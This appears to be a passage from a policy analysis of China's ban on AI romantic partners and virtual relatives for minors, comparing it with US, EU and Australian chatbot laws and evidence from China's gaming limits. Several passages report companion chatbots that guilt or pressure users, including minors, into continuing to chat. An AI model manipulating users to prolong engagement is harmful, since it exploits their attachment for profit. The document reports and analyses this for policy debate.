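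The best-known independent study, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), found no such success. It analysed more than seven billion hours of play on Chinese accounts in the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the 2019 limits began. The share of heavy players, defined as accounts used for more than four hours a day, six days a week, rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. The researchers did not conclude that the policy had backfired, because they had decided before seeing the data that only a doubling of the odds of heavy play would matter in practice. Heavy play increased by more in Belgium, Poland and Sweden over the same weeks.

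The study's main weakness is that its data did not include players' ages. Zendle and colleagues cite a Tencent report that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in this study, and the limits had stopped them all, the overall share of heavy players would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. A small increase among adults would have hidden that change. The data therefore can't show whether the policy failed or worked perfectly on minors. The researchers acknowledge the missing ages but still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation, which is more than the data can support.

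The data also came mainly from small companies' games. Zendle and colleagues suggest that minors may have shared adults' accounts or moved from large companies that obeyed the rules to small ones that didn't. Bao (2024), an undergraduate thesis, found some evidence of such a move. After the 2021 notice, downloads fell for games with strict compliance and rose for games with weak compliance. Download data don't show who installed a game, so this only hints that minors switched.

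Later studies with data on players' ages found that the 2021 limits reduced gaming. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) used a national survey to compare changes in minors' and young adults' habits. Minors' gaming and internet use fell sharply, and Wang found "substantial but incomplete compliance". An earlier version of the paper, which studied people aged 16 to 19, estimated that internet use fell by 56 minutes a day. It also cites reports from parents and pupils that about a third of minors had used a parent's account to get around the limits.

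Other surveys give lower figures for borrowed identities. *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 430 young people who had played for at least two hours a day before the 2021 limits. Three months after the limits began, 14% said they used a relative's identity and 3% said they rented an account. Teachers had introduced the study, which may have discouraged some from admitting to either.

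Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, objected that this study left out the 2019 limits, which already applied. Anyone who played online for two hours on an ordinary day was over the legal limit of 90 minutes, so many of the 430 had presumably been getting around the 2019 rule before the researchers asked whether they obeyed the 2021 one.

The team replied with a larger sample in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (2025). Of 2,715 pupils, 93.6% reported that they complied, and average gaming time fell from about 60 to 44 minutes a day. That is still about five hours a week, while the law allowed three in a week without a public holiday. The researchers note that the pupils may have included offline games, which the limits don't cover. Unless that explains the difference, many pupils who said they complied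 did not.

*Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also found that phone gaming fell among 459 rural adolescents over a year. Among those who scored as addicted to their phones at the start, it fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may be due to the children getting older. Yang and colleagues also warn that some children borrow a relative's phone or trick family members into completing a face scan, so even the strongest check depends on the adults at home.

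The surveys make it likely that the gaming limits reduced play but that a sizeable minority of minors evaded them. The AI ban could be less effective, because online games must verify every player against a national system, while in August six of the eight companion apps let users skip the question about their age. Minors can also legally play games for a few hours a week but cannot legally have an AI partner at all, which gives those who want one more reason to borrow an ID. However, the largest assistants withdrew their personas for all users, so a borrowed ID no longer gives minors access to them.

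Children who did stop gaming often turned to other screens. In the 2024 survey by Zhou and colleagues, 59% of the heavy gamers said they watched short videos when they couldn't play, while 38% went out with family or friends and 36% played sports. Wang's *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming* found a similar shift towards social media and e-books in estimated data on iPhone apps. A teenager who loses an AI girlfriend might likewise turn to friends, videos or conversations with a general assistant that has no persona.

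Wang found that less gaming brought no detectable short-term improvement in school results and no clear increase in study time. There were also some signs of lower mental well-being. If researchers eventually show that fewer minors have AI partners, they will still have to find out whether minors are less lonely.

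## Is a flat ban better than the alternatives?

Like China's Measures, most of the newer American laws on AI companions require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to respond when a user mentions suicide. The Chinese and American rules differ most over romance that is neither sexual nor dangerous.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl has given a companion app her real age and talks to an AI boyfriend for two and a half hours without a break every evening. The persona is affectionate but never explicit, and it asks her to stay when she says good night. The table shows what each set of rules would mean for her if she lived under it.

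| Rules | The AI boyfriend | An AI friend instead | Notices in one evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Measures | Must end | Probably lawful | A usage reminder after two hours, plus "reality reminders" |
| California's SB 243 | May continue, without explicit content | Lawful | AI disclosure, but no break reminder |
| New York's law | May continue | Lawful | AI disclosure at the start |
| Oregon's SB 1546, from January 2027 | The company must try to prevent romantic statements | Lawful, within design limits | AI disclosure, but no break reminder |
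| Washington's HB 2225, from January 2027 | The company must try to prevent the romance | Lawful, within design limits | AI disclosure at the start and after one and two hours |
| Proposed US GUARD Act | No access | No access | None |

A country can combine these approaches. The Measures already include reminders, crisis duties and limits on manipulation, so the question for China is what the ban adds.

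### Disclosure and crisis duties

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. A girl who logs off after two and a half hours may never see that reminder. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct, but neither this rule nor the break reminder restricts a persona that tells a minor it loves them.

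New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, has no special rules for minors. Every user gets a notice at the start and every three hours after that, and companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

These duties are most useful in a crisis. In a July 2026 report, *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still rational people?"), Xin Yanyan and colleagues describe the lawsuit over Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm and that the company never intervened effectively. OpenAI replied that he had bypassed its safeguards and had been at risk for years. The case had not reached trial when the report appeared. A duty to refer users to a crisis line addresses the alleged failure directly, whereas a ban on virtual partners would not cover ChatGPT, the general assistant he was using.

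The first version of SB 243 would have stopped companies from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them chatting, as Xin recounts in the earlier comparison of Chinese and American rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify state intervention. Legislators dropped the clause, along with a requirement for outside audits that business groups had opposed.

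The American penalties can exceed China's. New York's attorney general can seek up to US$15,000 a day, so two days at that rate would match the highest fine in the Measures. In California, users can sue for their actual losses or US$1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but they must show a real injury. That would be hard for a minor who is happy with an AI partner.

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed more child-protection laws, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Another bill, SB 1119, would amend the section of SB 243 on duties to minors. It passed the state Assembly on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

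Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required companies to disclose that chatbots are not human, as IAPP notes. Its AI Act also forbids AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. To use this rule against the girl's AI boyfriend, a regulator would have to show that such harm was likely. Australia's binding industry codes, which have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026, aim to keep sexual and self-harm material from minors but don't forbid an affectionate relationship in itself.

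### Limits on manipulative design

Washington's law comes closest to China's ban on virtual partners, although it regulates chatbot design. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", including "mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds", if they know that a user is a minor or aim the chatbot at minors. The girl's AI boyfriend would therefore be a problem under this law even if it never asked her to stay.

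Washington's list also prohibits much that an AI friend might do, such as making a child feel guilty for leaving, encouraging secrets from parents, promoting exclusive reliance on itself or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. China's general rules on manipulation and dependence cover similar conduct, but Washington's examples give companies a clearer idea of what to test for.

Washington does not ban virtual relatives. An AI brother that listens, encourages the girl to see her friends and lets her log off would probably be lawful there, but not in China. However, Washington's definition of a companion includes some general assistants, because it covers chatbots that give human-like answers and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. A general assistant that plays a teenager's girlfriend for three weeks would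 probably be covered, whereas the Measures leave that case unclear.

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) applies when a company knows or "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor. This is better than requiring actual knowledge, which rewards companies for not finding out users' ages. The law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent statements that simulate romantic interest in the user or emotional dependence on them. It also restricts both reward systems designed to prolong use and appeals to guilt when a user wants to leave.

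But Oregon's wording may leave two gaps. It lists romantic statements among those that would make a reasonable person think they were talking to a human. A company could argue that "I love you" doesn't have that effect when the persona has just said it is an AI. A court might well reject this argument, since the legislature expressly named romantic interest. The definition of a companion also requires that the system ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, so a company might try to avoid the law by removing those questions.

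The two laws also differ in who can enforce them. Oregon lets injured users sue for at least US$1,000 per violation. Washington treats a violation as an unfair practice under its consumer protection act, which generally requires private plaintiffs to show injury to their business or property. A girl who had paid for messages might have a claim, but one who had only been hurt emotionally would probably have to rely on the attorney general to act.

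### Keeping minors out of companion chat

Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. It announced the change about four weeks ahead and in the meantime limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then less. Minors could still use characters to make stories and videos. Under this policy, the girl would have lost her AI boyfriend and any AI friend that might have replaced it.

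OpenAI chose a narrower restriction for ChatGPT. Just Security reports that users OpenAI identifies as probably under 18 may get a version with less romantic role play and other unsuitable content. This resembles China's ban on partners, but teenagers can still use the assistant.

The GUARD Act, a US federal bill, would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to verify users' ages, according to Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. As introduced, it counted chatbots designed to simulate friendship as companions, so it would go well beyond Article 14. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, and the law firm Covington reported that it then awaited a full Senate vote.

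Congress had not settled on one approach by late summer. On 30 July two senators introduced a bill to bar chatbots from romantic interactions with children, as News 12 reported in *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four other proposals on children's online safety, some of which covered chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* says they set up a conflict with a package the House had already passed.

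California's experience shows how hard it is to define which AI products minors may not use. Its legislature passed *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit exchanges. Tech Policy Press reported the objection that the bill would also affect many other AI tools, including education products. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he feared that it would amount to a total ban on conversational AI for minors. His fear was reasonable, because companies can't guarantee that a language model will never say something harmful. China avoids this problem by banning the roles of romantic partner and relative, which companies can remove from their products.

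An American ban would also have to survive a free-speech challenge. In the Florida mother's suit against Character.AI, Judge Anne Conway declined in May 2025 to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage and let the product-liability claims continue. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed that decision.

### What a ban adds

A rule against manipulation would be enough to stop an AI boyfriend from pleading with a girl to stay. To justify a ban, supporters therefore have to explain why she also shouldn't have one that says good night without complaint and never asks for money.

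Xin and colleagues repeat an argument from the American lawsuits that the part of the brain responsible for impulse control and long-term planning keeps developing until about 25. A 15-year-old may therefore find it harder than an adult would to limit a relationship with an AI that is always available. This is a good reason to protect teenagers more than adults, but it doesn't show that 18 is the right threshold or that an AI boyfriend is riskier than an AI best friend.

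The company's incentives are a stronger argument. A companion app earns more when users stay longer or pay to continue a relationship, so the company profits from the user's attachment even when the AI boyfriend is gentle. Xin cites a Harvard Business School study of companion apps that responded to users' goodbyes with guilt, emotional pressure or hints that they would miss something. Users often kept talking out of politeness. A company may remove the worst of these messages and still train its model to be hard to leave. Senator Josh Hawley, who introduced the GUARD Act, said that no amount of profit justified the destruction of families.

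Parents can't judge the risk well. A mother who approves an AI boyfriend can't know what the persona will be like after three months of conversation with her daughter, and reading every message to find out would be a serious intrusion. But China relies on parents' judgment for AI friends of children under 14, where parents face much the same difficulty. The argument therefore supports limits on AI companions in general as much as it supports a ban on romantic partners and virtual relatives.

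A ban is also easier to enforce, at least in clear cases. An inspector can ask a persona in minor mode to be a boyfriend and record the answer within minutes, while proving dependence takes much longer. In *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), Reason Foundation, an American free-market think tank, criticised the state's bill as vague and called for testable requirements based on concrete product features. To identify "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment", for example, an inspector must judge both how much praise is too much and what the praise is meant to do.

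However, Washington's list includes romance, which is as easy to test for as the virtual partners China bans, so a law on design can contain a clear rule. China's ban is also less clear in borderline cases, where a regulator has to decide whether an AI that acts as an affectionate friend or calls itself an older brother is too intimate.

### The objections, and how well the replies work

The evidence that AI romance harms minors is weak, and there is even less evidence about virtual relatives. Common Sense Media said in 2025 that research clearly showed AI companions were unsafe for anyone under 18, but the research doesn't support a claim that strong. Supporters of a ban can reply that governments often restrict products for children before they have proof of harm. This is a fair reply if children lose little from the restriction. It would be more convincing if the Measures required a review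 after two or three years, because a precaution should be revised if the evidence changes.

The ban has a real downside for some children. An isolated teenager may find an AI boyfriend comforting, and a bereaved child may want to keep talking to a recreated grandmother. The teenager can still have an AI friend under Chinese law, if a company offers one, but the bereaved child has no close lawful substitute because they want to talk to that particular relative. A narrow exception for personas used under a therapist's supervision would answer this objection better than a general appeal to children's safety. It would need careful limits, though, because it's unclear whether these personas help children grieve or make grieving harder.

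How a relationship ends also matters. China published the Measures three months before they took effect, but some users had less than two weeks' notice that their personas would close. Character.AI gave teenagers a little time to adjust by reducing access gradually. A regulator could require a similar phase-out for existing users, with a final conversation that explains the closure and suggests other people to talk to, without weakening the ban for new users.

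A single rule for 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds is hard to defend on developmental grounds. A 17-year-old is allowed to have a human boyfriend but not an AI one. Unlike a human boyfriend, an AI one can be designed to keep her online, and any age limit will be arbitrary for people near it, but neither point explains why the law has only one limit. China's age of sexual consent is already 14. The country could let 16- and 17-year-olds have romantic personas with no sexual content, no payments and a strict time limit, although companies would then have to distinguish between 15- and 16-year-olds.

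Any rule for minors that relies on age checks, not just a ban, also reduces adults' privacy. How much depends on when a check is required. SB 243's duties to minors apply only when a company knows a user's age, so they require the least checking but miss the most children. The GUARD Act would require checks on everyone who uses a chatbot, including people who use it only for tasks like spreadsheets. The Measures fall between the two. Only rules that apply equally to all ages, such as New York's, avoid this privacy loss.

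Finally, a ban may push teenagers to less careful apps. Just Security points out that China's largest platforms shut their persona features while smaller apps kept running. Supporters can reply that regulators should pursue the smaller apps too, but a teenager who is denied an AI romance still has more reason to look elsewhere than one whose app only sends reminders. Excluding minors from all companion chat would probably make this worse, because those who only wanted an AI friend would also have a reason to leave.

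In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, rejects blanket bans and age verification as ineffective methods borrowed from social media policy. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. This criticism applies more to the GUARD Act than to Article 14, which still lets teenagers use AI for most purposes. Parental controls also depend on attentive parents, whom the children most attached to an AI may not have.

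For the girl in the example, the best-supported combination is probably a rule against AI romance, limits on manipulation that also cover AI friends, and a requirement that companies respond when any user is in crisis. China and Washington have both adopted versions of this combination. The case for also banning virtual relatives is much weaker, because most of the arguments against AI romance don't apply to an AI brother, and the arguments about profit and attachment apply equally to an AI friend.

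### Dong and Wang on who needs protection

Dong Huijuan (董慧娟) and Wang Bin (汪彬), legal scholars at Xiamen University, want tighter definitions but don't propose lifting the ban. They argue that the Measures regulate some services too loosely and overlook some vulnerable people. They consider "emotional interaction" so abstract that regulators might spend time on harmless tools and have less for risky companions.

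They suggest four signs of an emotional service: it continues over time, adapts to a particular user, goes beyond the task to offer comfort, and exists mainly to build a relationship. A service need not show all four. Their proposed examples include AI pets, virtual idols and personas that act as relatives, teachers, students or colleagues. These signs and examples would make it easier to tell whether the Measures apply, but not whether an affectionate AI teacher counts as a "virtual intimate relationship".

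The final text also dropped the draft's definition of a provider. Dong and Wang would make the company that runs an app responsible for what its users experience, and give the supplier of the underlying model lighter duties. The supplier would bear more responsibility if it knew, or should have known, that a customer was using the model for something dangerous, such as AI girlfriends for 13-year-olds.

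Their main objection to the user categories is that the Measures recognise only minors, adults and the elderly. Under China's Civil Code, whether people can make legal decisions for themselves depends on their mental condition as well as their age. The EU's AI Act takes account of disability and social or economic circumstances, and Vietnam's AI law lists people without legal capacity among the vulnerable. A 30-year-old with a severe mental illness may be at greater risk from an AI partner than a contented 17-year-old, yet the Measures ban AI partners only for the 17-year-old.

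Dong and Wang propose a test like the suitability test a bank gives an investor before selling a risky product. Before opening a feature such as a customised partner, the app would assess the user with a questionnaire, behavioural signals and any medical report the user chose to share. A high-risk user might get a time limit or lose the most immersive features. The app would repeat the assessment when the user's behaviour changed, and users could ask a human to review the result.

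The idea deals with individual risk better than an age limit, but it would be hard to carry out. People who want an AI partner can learn which answers unlock it, just as children learn which birthday to enter. Companion apps would also hold even more sensitive information, although Dong and Wang would forbid its commercial use. Their draft clause would require a contact person's consent before someone with a mental health problem could use an emotional companion, which contradicts their explanation that the contact should not control access.

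### Dependence at every age

In a comparison of Chinese and American rules, Xin calls the American approach "procedural defence" because it relies mainly on notices, crisis referrals and court action after something goes wrong. Xin calls the Chinese approach "active regulation" because it also governs product design and involves regulators before launch.

The contrast is useful but somewhat dated. Xin compares two American states with a Chinese draft that had no ban on virtual partners for minors. Washington's list of manipulative techniques doesn't fit the description of American law as letting users decide how close to get to an AI, at least for minors. Xin accepts that neither approach has yet proved effective, and that China still has to balance users' autonomy against the company's duty to intervene.

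In the July report, Xin and colleagues extend the argument to adults. They say a notice can't protect someone whose judgment the product wears down, because notices are designed for rational users who will act on them. They want companies to watch for risks that build up over a relationship and to add "protective friction", deliberate interruptions or delays that make it easier to stop. For example, an app might wait a minute before reopening a conversation at two in the morning.

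Just Security reaches a similar conclusion about American policy. It argues that the United States should treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right for users of all ages, ideally under federal law, instead of concentrating on children, suicide and disclosure. It doesn't recommend copying China's system, because the two countries differ in politics and free-speech law, but it values the Chinese rules for addressing dependence in product design before someone is hurt.

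This argument shows a limit of any ban for minors. When the girl turns eighteen, she may have her AI boyfriend back. The same company would earn money from it, and she might have no more experience of human relationships than before. China's general rules against manipulation and induced dependence would still protect her, but in most American states she would have little protection beyond disclosure and crisis referrals. Rules for all ages would also let companies restrict a harmful design without first identifying every minor.

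But dependence is much harder to define than a virtual partner. Just Security acknowledges that what comforts one person may make another dependent, and that China's security assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence. A workable law would probably have to prohibit particular practices, such as making users feel guilty for leaving, and require companies to report signs of heavy use. American regulators have made little progress towards such a law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assessed the safety of their companion chatbots, but nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.
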